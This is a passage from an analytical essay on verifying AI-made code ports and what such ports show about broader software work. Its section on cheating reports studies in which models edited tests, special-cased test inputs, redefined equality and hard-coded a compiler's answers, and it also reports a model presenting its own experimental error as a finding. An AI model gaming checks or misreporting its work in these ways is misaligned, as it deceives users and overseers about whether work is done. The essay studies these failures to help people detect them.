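*Bridging Functional Correctness and Runtime Efficiency Gaps in LLM-Based Code Translation* (2026) found that one model's Python translations of C programs generally ran slower than Python written by people. It proposes generating several translations, from cautious to heavily optimized, and having another model compare them in pairs for correctness and speed. A team with a working original can also time both versions on a small input and on one ten times larger. If the larger input takes the old program ten times as long and the new one a hundred times as long, the port probably uses a worse algorithm.

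### Equal scores, different programs

In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) describe a port they guided with benchmark scores at the bank JP Morgan Chase, where they work. They report that a model translated Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 648,000 lines of Rust to 41,000 lines of Python.

Both line counts need correcting. The paper's own breakdown by module lists 52,685 lines of Python, and it appears to count the same 181,903 lines of Rust twice, once for each of the two Python modules that replace them. If those lines are counted once, the original has about 467,000 lines and the port is about nine times smaller, not 16. Python needs fewer lines than Rust for the same job, but a ninefold difference is still a good reason to check what is missing.

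They compared the versions on 80 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 80 reported bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Both versions used the same model, GPT-5.4:

| Benchmark | Rust original | Python port |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 38 solved | 34 solved |
| SWE-bench Verified | 56 solved | 59 solved |

The Rust and Python versions have similar scores, but they solved different sets of tasks on Terminal-Bench. Both solved 25 tasks, the Rust version alone solved another 13, and the Python version alone solved another 9. The benchmark has more than 72 tasks, so the two versions could have had the same totals, 38 and 34, with no solved tasks in common.

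Wang and Sengupta attribute the differences to chance and to small differences in the environment. This is plausible, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Twenty-two coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 13 to 9 about half the time. Running the Rust version twice and counting the tasks on which the two runs gave different results would test this explanation. If that count was also about 22, the benchmark would provide no evidence that the programs differed. The paper doesn't give this count.

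Even a perfect match would leave large parts of the program untested. Both versions ran with the sandbox off. The sandbox limits which files and network connections the agent may use, so the port could have lost that protection without lowering its score. The benchmark also bypassed the interactive screen, which the port rewrites in 5,532 lines of Python, compared with 94,675 lines of Rust in the original. New features can also offset lost ones in the score. The port recovers from several server errors that the original can't handle, which may have raised its score.

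The benchmarks found real faults in the port. It had been requesting a tool from OpenAI's servers in a form they rejected, then falling back on an older interface every time, and no unit test caught this. The paper also reports that 2,621 unit tests passed while the first Terminal-Bench score was 0%. This is its most striking contrast, but it is weaker evidence because the score came from a makeshift adapter that didn't use the ported agent at all.

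A better test of whether the two versions behave alike is to give both the same recorded replies from the model and compare the commands they run, much as Anthropic did with its API. Wang and Sengupta had some direct comparisons of this kind, for message formats and screen output.

### Cheating on the tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models cheat on tests. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. If the description implied that a function should return 2, for example, the test might require 3. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating.

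On tasks in real projects with many files, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On single functions with one wrong value, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. The models had four methods:

- They edited the tests.
- They recognized the test's input and returned the answer it wanted.
- They counted calls to a function and changed the answer on a later call.
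- They redefined `==` so that a comparison always came out true.

Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used all four methods. Two changes to the instructions made a large difference:

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order to stop and report faulty tests | GPT-5, single functions | 92% | 1% |
| Strict order to stop and report faulty tests | GPT-5, whole projects | 66% | 54% |
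| Option to hand the task to a person | GPT-5, whole projects | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | o3, whole projects | 49% | 12% |

The strict instruction was far less effective on whole projects, which are closer to a port. The option to give up reduced cheating substantially in OpenAI's models but much less in Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop and stopped the models from editing the tests, but it didn't stop them from cheating in the other three ways.

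These rates would overstate cheating in a port, where an honest solution exists because the original passes its own tests. But an agent that has failed a test many times may be just as likely to cheat. When Zhong and colleagues let the models submit repeatedly, honest successes rose from 80% to 83% on average and cheating rose from 33% to 38%. Ports depend on repeated attempts, so it is worth giving the agent a way to report that it is stuck. After their agents had written wrappers, Li and colleagues similarly told them that a genuine partial translation was worth more than a wrapper that passed every test.

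*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that can be solved honestly. Agents had to build 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. They could see the tests that checked each feature alone, but not the tests that combined features.

One agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran GCC on the visible test programs and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The program it produced looked up each test in the table and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run discarded the real compiler because it kept whichever version passed more visible tests.

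Deliberate cheating like this was rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database joined tables and grouped rows in separate pieces of code, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Much of the gap between the two scores looks more like bad design than "reward hacking", which is what Zhao and colleagues call all of it.

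Letting the agent see tests that combine features reduced the difference from 35 percentage points to 9 for a database. But it increased the difference by 25 points for the C compiler, where the extra tests imposed conflicting requirements on closely connected code.

They also tested Carlini's C compiler, which agents had built using a large suite of valid C programs as tests. It handled more than 97% of valid programs that combined features, but it also accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. No test in the original suite checked that an invalid program produced an error. Regehr's random programs couldn't have exposed this either, because they are all valid. This gap is easy to close for a port, because a team can feed invalid inputs to the old program and record which ones it rejects.

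### Code that works but nobody understands

Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues (2026), in *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust*, compared four Rust versions of seven small command-line programs from the GNU project. C2Rust translated one version by fixed rules. In another, a model cleaned up C2Rust's output, and in a third, called TranslationGym, a model translated the C directly, one function at a time. People wrote the fourth. The versions differed enormously in length:

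| Program | C2Rust | C2Rust with a model | Model directly | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pwd` | 5,859 lines | 5,733 | 1,879 | 163 |
| `cat` | 7,460 lines | 7,280 | 2,575 | 890 |
| All seven | 65,117 lines | 62,443 | 23,390 | 10,465 |

`pwd` prints the name of the current folder. A programmer who has to change it would much rather read 163 lines than 1,879.

The researchers sorted possible faults into 18 categories, using Clippy (a standard tool that checks Rust code for common problems), GPT-4o and their own inspection. Direct translation by a model removed some `unsafe` and awkward code but often introduced new risks, such as crashes, slower code and errors when several threads run at once. None of the automatic methods consistently matched people, whose own code still had many readability problems. The comparison also favors long programs because it counts warnings per 1,000 lines,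 so if two versions have the same number of warnings and one is twice as long, the longer one has half the warning rate.

Much of the awkwardness comes from following the old source too closely. *Beyond Source Code* (2026) tested this by having models translate 300 C programs from the code, from a written description of what the program does, or from both. Translations from the description alone had about a sixth as many `unsafe` blocks and fewer than half as many style warnings as translations from the code alone. Giving the model both offered the best balance, with 98.3% of tests passed and cleaner code than from the source alone.

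The programs came from a collection of short solutions to programming exercises, which are easy to describe. A large old program may have no accurate description, and some details, such as the two-character fixes that Spolsky wanted to keep, exist only in the code. A close copy like Bun's also stays readable to people who knew the original.

A team can lose its understanding of a program without noticing. Some researchers call this cognitive debt. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes it as the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it needs to understand to work on it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which is based on practitioners' accounts, warns that the debt can stay hidden as long as the code works and the tests pass. Developers who no longer understand a system also become worse at directing and checking the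 AI that works on it.

Some teams knowingly accept code they don't understand. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one developer said that when a bug appears in code people can't understand, they give it to the AI to fix and then run the regression tests. This works if the tests cover whatever the fix might break, but it is riskier when the original bug got past those same tests.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* recommends using code review to check whether someone understands a change, by asking about the reasoning and assumptions behind it as well as what the code does. A model can supply a plausible explanation, but people who read it may not gain a lasting understanding. These studies concern AI-written code in general. Most of the large ports are less than a year old, so there is little evidence yet about how much work they take to maintain.

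A job advertisement that Galen Hunt of Microsoft posted in December 2025 shows how large the problem could become. It set a target of one million lines of code per engineer per month, or about 50,000 per working day. Hunt soon explained that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows with AI. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Arie van Deursen calls the suggestion that a few engineers could modernize a system of several million lines in months dangerously naive. He advises organizations to use the old system to generate tests, and to keep people who know what it should do and can judge any differences.

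### Testing the tests with deliberate mistakes

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects mistakes. A tool makes a small change to the program, producing a "mutant", and runs the tests. A test that fails has "killed" the mutant, but if all the tests pass, the suite has missed a mistake of that kind. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

The three tests of the earlier February function covered the years 2023, 2024 and 2000. Here is how they do against four mutants, with and without a fourth test for 1900:

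| Change to the function | Three tests | With 1900 added |
|---|---|---|
| `year % 4 == 0` becomes `year % 4 != 0` | Killed | Killed |
| `year % 400` becomes `year % 401` | Killed | Killed |
| `return 28` for century years becomes `return 29` | Missed | Killed |
| `year % 100` becomes `year % 101` | Missed | Killed |

One more test raises the score from 50% to 100%, and the surviving mutants show what that test should cover. Some mutants can't be killed, because the change doesn't affect the program's behavior. In Python, for instance, `year % 100` is never negative, so replacing `== 0` with `<= 0` gives the same answers for every year. Someone has to recognize such cases or accept a score below 100%.

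The main drawback of mutation testing is the computer time it takes. If a suite takes ten minutes, running it on 120 mutants takes 20 hours on one machine, so large projects usually test a sample.

Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, used this method on tests that agents had translated. They took 50 C++ projects of up to 10,000 lines, gave three agents both the C++ and a finished Rust version, and asked them to translate the tests. The agents used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. On average, the results were a little worse than the originals:

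| Measure | Original C++ tests | Translated Rust tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants killed | 55.9% | 48.9–51.4% |
| Unusual inputs covered | 34.0% | 28.7–29.7% |
| Lines of code run | 74.7% | 61.2–65.1% |

Even the original, human-written tests missed 44% of the mutants. A port could therefore pass tests like these and still contain many small mistakes.

Some translations were much worse than the averages suggest. The translated tests killed fewer mutants than the originals in 55% of the projects, and in the worst case the mutation score fell by nearly 70%. The three agents usually did about equally well on the same project, so switching agents probably wouldn't have helped much. Anthropic found its weakened assertions by inspection, but a mutation score for each part of the program would have shown where to look first.

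Agents that wrote new tests from the Rust code, without seeing the old tests, nearly always killed at least as many mutants as the translated tests did. But new tests aren't a good substitute in a port, because an agent that works only from the new code may take whatever that code does as correct. In a separate experiment, Pasternak and colleagues read the records of 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests. In 11% of them, the agent kept a test with a faulty idea of the right answer, sometimes after recognizing that the program's behaviour was wrong. Such a test earns a good mutation score because it catches later changes, but it passes when the port already contains the mistake, so the expected answers have to come from the old program.

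A rougher check is to replace each function with a stub that does nothing. Any test that still passes wasn't checking that function. This takes far fewer runs than mutation testing and would quickly expose a test suite that passes with stubs like those in the Bun port.

### Finding the inputs that nobody thought of

Mutation testing shows that a test is missing, but someone still has to write it. Fuzzing generates inputs automatically, but by itself it mainly finds crashes. For a port, a team can combine fuzzing with differential testing, as Regehr did with the C compiler. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes the same combination for translations from C to Rust, with a time limit on the search.

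Random inputs are easy to generate, but they rarely reach code that runs only for one particular value. If a program handles a single 32-bit account number differently from the rest, a random 32-bit number has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching it. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes work on this problem at American Express. The researchers ran COBOL programs and their Java ports side by side on ordinary computers, with stand-ins for the mainframe services the programs normally use.

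An agent then searched for inputs that would reach new branches, the alternative paths through the code. When that search stopped making progress, the agent made changes designed to reach more branches while keeping the two programs equivalent. The tests reached nearly every branch of two open-source programs and 91.9% of the branches in an internal one. This is encouraging for companies whose old code has few tests, but the largest program had only 4,114 lines, and a test can reach a branch without trying every value that matters there.

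Property-based testing is useful when there is no exact answer to compare with, perhaps because the old program no longer runs. The tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. In the calendar, for example, any 400 consecutive years include exactly 97 leap years:

```python
def follows_rule(start):
    years = range(start, start + 400)
    return sum(february_days(y) == 29 for y in years) == 97
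```

The faulty port from earlier, which kept only the last line of the function, fails for every starting year because it counts 100 leap years. But a function that put the right number of leap years in the wrong places would pass. A common rule for file formats, that compressing and then decompressing a file must give back the original, has a similar weakness. A port can pass this test and still be unable to read any file the old program made. Compressing with one version and decompressing with the other fixes this. None of the large ports described earlier relied on property-based testing as its main check.

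A proof of equivalence covers every input, and a short one is possible for the February function. The old function and the faulty port use the year only to test whether it is divisible by 4, 100 or 400, so their answers repeat every 400 years. If they agreed on 400 consecutive years, they would agree on all years. They disagree on three years in every 400, so the proof fails, and checking the cycle identifies those years. Unlike a test, this method requires examining the code of both functions.

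For less tidy code, a tool can run the old and new versions of each function with a symbol in place of the input. It builds a formula for the result of each path through the function, then uses a solver, a program for logical problems, to check whether any input makes the old and new formulas give different results. The main obstacle is the number of paths, since thirty independent yes-or-no decisions produce more than a billion.

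*RustAssure* (2025) applied this method to a model's translations of five C codebases. About 90% of the functions compiled, and 72% of those returned equivalent results, or about 65% of all the functions. Some of the functions whose results differed may still be acceptable, since good Rust often represents a missing value or an error differently from C. Whole programs are much harder. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) mentions that VERT, an earlier system for verified translation by language models, worked on small slices of real C projects. Comparing return values also doesn't check a function's other effects, such as writing to a file or changing data that other functions use.

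## How much do successful ports tell us about other software work?

Anyone checking a port can run the old program to find out what the new one should do, which isn't possible when the program has no predecessor. It is roughly true that models in the ports of 2026 rebuilt in days what had taken teams years. But this would show that models can do most software work at that speed only if the teams had spent those years on the same work that the models did in days.

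### Where did the years go?

Bun was about five years old when models ported it in eleven days. In those years, people had decided which commands it should have, how closely it should imitate Node.js and how it should treat a badly written settings file. The port kept nearly all of those decisions. Sumner compared the eleven days with the year that three engineers would have needed to port Bun by hand, which is fair because both figures are for a port. The eleven days can't be fairly compared with the five years, which included the work of designing Bun.

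Engineer's Codex reports that Toub spent roughly three weeks of his own time on GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime, and that he thinks the job would have taken a whole team a year or two before agents. By that estimate, agents made the port much faster, but the figures don't show how long a model would have needed to work out what a coding assistant's runtime should do.

Line counts don't show the difference between porting software and developing it, because they include only the code that was kept. Suppose a shop's programmers write three versions of a payment page, each 2,000 lines long, try them on customers and keep the best. They wrote 6,000 lines and had to find out which 4,000 to delete, while a port only requires translating the 2,000 that remain.

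Claims about engineer-years saved also assume that engineers would otherwise have done the work. Sumner says nobody would have ported Bun by hand, and Asana had given its remaining test files such low priority that it expected them to take five years. A company that would never have paid engineers for a project doesn't save their salaries when a model does the work cheaply. It gains whatever the result is worth, which may be more or less than the estimated salaries.

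The effect of faster coding also depends on what else a project involves. Here are two projects that would each take a team 12 months, with invented numbers and a model that writes and tests code 30 times as fast:

| | Port | New product |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing code, without the model | 11 months | 4 months |
| Everything else, such as talking to customers | 1 month | 8 months |
| Total with the model | 1.4 months | 8.1 months |
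| Speed-up | 8.8 times | 1.5 times |

The model is equally good in both columns, but anyone who had seen only the port would overestimate the speed-up for the new product about sixfold. But the eight months aren't fixed. Teams plan at length partly because writing code takes a lot of work, which is wasted if they throw the code away. If models reduce that work, the planning may get shorter too.

### An invoicing program, ported and designed

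Imagine a wholesaler that has used the same invoicing program for twenty years and wants it in a modern language. A new bicycle-hire company has never sent an invoice and wants a program designed for it. Both use the same model, but they get their right answers from different places:

| Question | Porting the wholesaler's program | Designing the bicycle company's program |
|---|---|---|
| What must an invoice contain? | Any old invoice | Tax law for some parts, the owner for the rest |
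| How should the program round tax? | The old program's output | Tax law, or an accountant where the law leaves a choice |
| What happens when a client pays only half? | The old program's output | The owner, who may not have thought about it |
| Does the code follow these rules? | A comparison with past invoices | Tests that somebody writes from the answers above |
| Can the staff use the screens? | The staff's experience of the old screens | Watching the staff try |
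| Is the program finished? | The outputs match, and someone has explained every difference | The company accepts the program and keeps using it |

The rounding of tax shows how small such a question can be. This invoice has three items at 1.04 each, with tax at 20%:

```python
prices = [104, 104, 104]                           # in cents
per_line = sum(round(p * 0.20) for p in prices)    # 63
per_invoice = round(sum(prices) * 0.20)            # 62
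```

The wholesaler's old program uses one of the two methods, and the model can find out which by running a single invoice through it. The team can then put 50,000 old invoices through both versions and compare the results to the cent. For the bicycle company, both calculations run without errors, and tests that the model writes from its own guess will pass either way. Tax law may require one method. If it allows both, the better choice depends on facts outside the code, such as whether clients check the tax on each line.

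Payments are harder, because the right answer may not exist yet. The model can propose a sensible default because it has learned from many other invoicing programs. In the spring, hotels start hiring bicycles for their guests, and one of them pays 40 invoices with a single transfer. A design that ties each payment to one invoice no longer works, although every test still passes. More careful programming in the winter wouldn't have prevented this, since the company had no hotel clients yet.

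The two jobs overlap. If the wholesaler's program has been rounding wrongly for years, somebody has to decide whether the port should copy the mistake. The bicycle company can also use many existing oracles, such as published tax rates, a standard format for electronic invoices, and the bookkeeping rule that debits must equal credits. If it had been sending invoices from a spreadsheet, those would be test cases too. A model could therefore write much of the new program almost as it would write a port. The undecided questions might affect only a few hundred lines but still take most of the project's time to settle.

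Changes to a company's existing billing code fall somewhere between these two jobs. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private codebases, including calculating taxes, getting bills right and moving customers. The best of eight combinations of model and agent program, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, or 31 of 80 if the 640 attempts were divided equally. The agents had existing code and conventions to follow, and the code wasn't on the public internet, so the models were unlikely to have memorized the solutions. But each task accounts for ten percentage points of the score, so a different choice of ten tasks could easily have produced a quite different result.

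### Which ports do people hear about?

The published cases are a selected group even among ports. Suppose 100 companies attempt a large port and 40 succeed. If half of the successful companies write about their port, but only one in 30 of the others do, readers will see 20 successes and two failures, which makes a 40% success rate look like 91%.

The known failures fit this picture, since they were reported in accounts of later attempts that worked. Cloudflare had failed once before to reimplement Next.js, and Ronacher had given up on an earlier port of MiniJinja. Six days into the Bun port, Sumner still thought he would probably throw it away, and a blog post about an abandoned experiment would have been much less interesting.

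Many of the best-documented cases also come from companies that sell the models. Anthropic owns Bun and wrote the accounts of the Messages API and the C compiler. GitHub sells Copilot, and OpenAI publicized Asana's conversion. Even if each account is accurate, the companies may have chosen projects that make their products look good. But Kling and Ronacher had no model to sell, and their ports also worked.

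Bun, vinext, the Copilot runtime, LibJS and the C compiler are unusual programs because they all help people write or run code. The makers of such tools use them every day, often have a published standard to follow, and routinely write tests. Old business software may have none of these advantages.

Van Deursen argues in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* that the owners of legacy software need good tests and people who know what it should do before anyone translates it. They also have to break the dependencies between components, make the code more uniform, and arrange for old and new versions to run side by side. He thinks Microsoft is probably well placed already, but sees no shortcut for the systems behind taxes, payments and social security. The organizations that run those systems could spend a long time preparing, even if the port itself took only eleven days.

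Apps with graphical interfaces may also need more human work, because a team can't check whether scrolling feels right by comparing bytes. Engineer's Codex reports that six engineers took 12 weeks to rebuild Shopify's Shop app, or 72 engineer-weeks, compared with Toub's three weeks plus his colleagues' reviews. The projects differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

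Open-source maintainers are responsible for any code they accept, so they check for problems that tests rarely cover, such as code that duplicates what the project already has. Their decisions are therefore a useful measure of work that has only a partial oracle.

In a March 2026 study, four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 bug fixes written by five models. The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, and all but a few of the fixes had passed its tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They weren't told who had written each fix. Because such decisions vary this much, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%.

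After this correction, the acceptance rate still averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or failed to fix the bug.

Those models are now old (the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5), and each had one attempt, with no chance to respond to the maintainer's comments as a human contributor would. The original fixes were also small, averaging about 17 lines. The results are good evidence that passing the tests was a poor stand-in for a maintainer's approval in 2025, but weaker evidence about what current models can do with feedback.

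The coding company Cognition has built a test of the same question for newer models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, from June, as the first benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. For the second version, from October, more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, working with projects they maintain, and wrote grading criteria for each task, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score.

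Cognition shows what the test adds by contrasting it with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. In that task, the agent must build a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions specify which features to include and leave out, and hidden tests compare the results with those of NetworkX 3.4.2. The task is a reimplementation checked against the old program, and Cognition uses it to illustrate the detailed specifications that models have become very good at following.

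FrontierCode's instructions are more like a colleague's message. A user might report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug also exists in a neighbouring part. An agent that repairs only the first has done what the user wrote but not what the user wanted, and it loses marks for that. Here are some of the launch scores, next to those from version 1.1:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop, in percentage points |
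|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The models' scores differ much more on the second version, which has 43% more blocking criteria and needs larger changes. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison.

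That figure is an average score, not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge. No solution can score more than 100%, so on average at least 49.1% of them must have met every blocking criterion. If the solutions that met every criterion scored 80% each, they would make up about 61% of the total.

The standard may also be stricter than everyday practice. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle faults in the merged code. Some human contributions that the project accepted might therefore fail. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in what counts as a good agent. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside review of the earlier version, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

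### Work that colleagues have to judge

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, much of which has no automatic check. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an October round in *The Epoch Brief*, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had handed it in.

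One task was to run a small pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs never produced an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An ordinary software test would have found nothing wrong, because the experiment ran and produced numbers and a conclusion. Catching the mistake required someone who knew what a sensible result looks like.

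In November, Epoch tested six newer models, and none met the employee standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work. A porting loop partly makes up for the first weakness, because the model has to try again when tests fail.

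"None on any task" makes the models look worse than they are, because the remaining tasks are, by design, ones they can't yet do. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. There are also few remaining tasks, most are not programming, and the standard is that of one small research group. But in October the models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement, as one would expect if success depends on having a clear right answer.

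### How much work could come to resemble a port?

There is still a good case for the original inference, because much of what companies pay programmers to do is far less open-ended than writing a bicycle company's software from nothing. Programmers upgrade libraries, move data, fix bugs and keep old features working while the underlying systems change. In each case, most of the existing behaviour should stay the same, so the current program can serve as the oracle for most of the result. Even if agents can do only this kind of work quickly, that would change the industry a great deal.

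Even celebrated original programs copy a lot from existing software. Sumner began Bun by porting someone else's transpiler, and Bun's developers now compare its output with that of Node.js. A language model writing an "original" program may therefore have many of the advantages it would have in a port.

People can also build oracles where none exist, and the benchmark FrontierCS 2 shows what models can do with one. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes how researchers at Berkeley took the code from 48 computer science papers and deleted the part that contained each paper's main contribution. An agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write a better replacement. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the published code on 28 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

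These agents weren't porting, because the code they had to beat had been removed. So models can do more than copy, provided that good solutions can be told from bad ones by measurement. The papers, however, supplied a problem already known to be worth solving, everything around the missing piece, and the workloads to test it on. The bicycle company would have to do the equivalent itself.

Doing so can take a long time. FrontierCode's developers needed more than 40 hours to prepare a single task, which may be longer than a good programmer would take to make the change. Most teams could spend less time, since they have to judge only one solution rather than every solution a model might submit. They can also reuse the tests. But as in the earlier formula for an oracle, new features need a new piece, ΔD, and someone has to decide what goes into it.

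Models might write that piece too. Krieger's overnight tests suggest they are already good at finding inputs that expose a difference between two programs. Deciding what is worth measuring seems harder. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, but designing a research evaluation is harder than writing acceptance tests for an invoicing program.

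Because models write code quickly, developers can also work around the missing specification by experimenting. Engineer's Codex notes that in new products the right behaviour often emerges through trial and error, and recommends running many more experiments and throwing most of the results away. The bicycle company could have a model build three payment screens in an afternoon, then give each to a different member of staff. It would learn more from a week of real use than from a month of meetings, though faster coding would not shorten that week.

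The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto sees the Bun port as evidence that the choice of programming language matters much less than it used to, because languages increasingly don't lock a project in (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thinks Bun could now be ported to "probably any language they want in roughly a week or two", and calls Rust expendable.

Hashimoto's point applies to new software as well as old, because a team can choose a language quickly if it can easily switch later. But Hashimoto made the remark on the day Sumner merged the port, and Bun's users waited 14 more weeks for a stable release. Languages also aren't interchangeable in every sense, since Sumner left Zig for checks that Rust's compiler makes and Zig's doesn't. Changing languages has become much easier for programs whose tests still work after the change, but a new program needs those tests first.

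### Are models catching up on open-ended work?

AI's current weakness at work that is hard to check may not last. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. He finds rapid progress almost everywhere, even on a benchmark of philosophical arguments, and thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, that the usual training methods still work when feedback is slow or noisy but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

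Recent history is a reason to take this seriously. In October, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had been more optimistic than most, and had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. That forecast was about checkable work, so its error is weak evidence about other work. His revenue figures are more relevant. Forecasters with strong records had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Customers evidently find the models useful, though coding may account for much of the revenue.

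Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Surprisingly, this can be true even if Todd is right about the lag. According to Newsroom America, METR's original measurements had the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months. Suppose open-ended work follows the same curve two years behind. Two years is six doublings, so the models can handle checkable tasks 2^6 = 64 times as long:

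| | Checkable work | Open-ended work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 64 hours | 1 hour | 63 hours |
| In four months | 128 hours | 2 hours | 126 hours |
| In eight months | 256 hours | 4 hours | 252 hours |

The lag stays at two years while the difference in hours keeps doubling. To tell whether models are falling further behind on open-ended work, we need to know whether the lag in years is growing.

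In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the task lengths implied by benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use the models. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If task lengths double every four months, the internal figures lag the benchmarks by about 20 months at OpenAI and 21 at Google. The gap is close to the size Todd claims, though Naam presents it as a rebuttal of the optimists.

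Naam's other finding is more of a problem for Todd. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolated benchmarks, so the lag was getting longer. Four months is a short period, though, and the staff may have been giving better models harder work.

Other evidence about the trend is mixed. In the maintainers' study, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate on tests, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. On Epoch's open-ended work, Fable's score rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November rounds while Astra's stayed at 65%, though the tasks and grading may not have been comparable between rounds.

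Kapoor and colleagues think the pace of change in society depends more on people and organizations than on what models can do. The port of the Messages API is an example, since a week of writing was followed by months of checking and review, even with a complete oracle. People designing a new product at a company would also have to agree on what they wanted.
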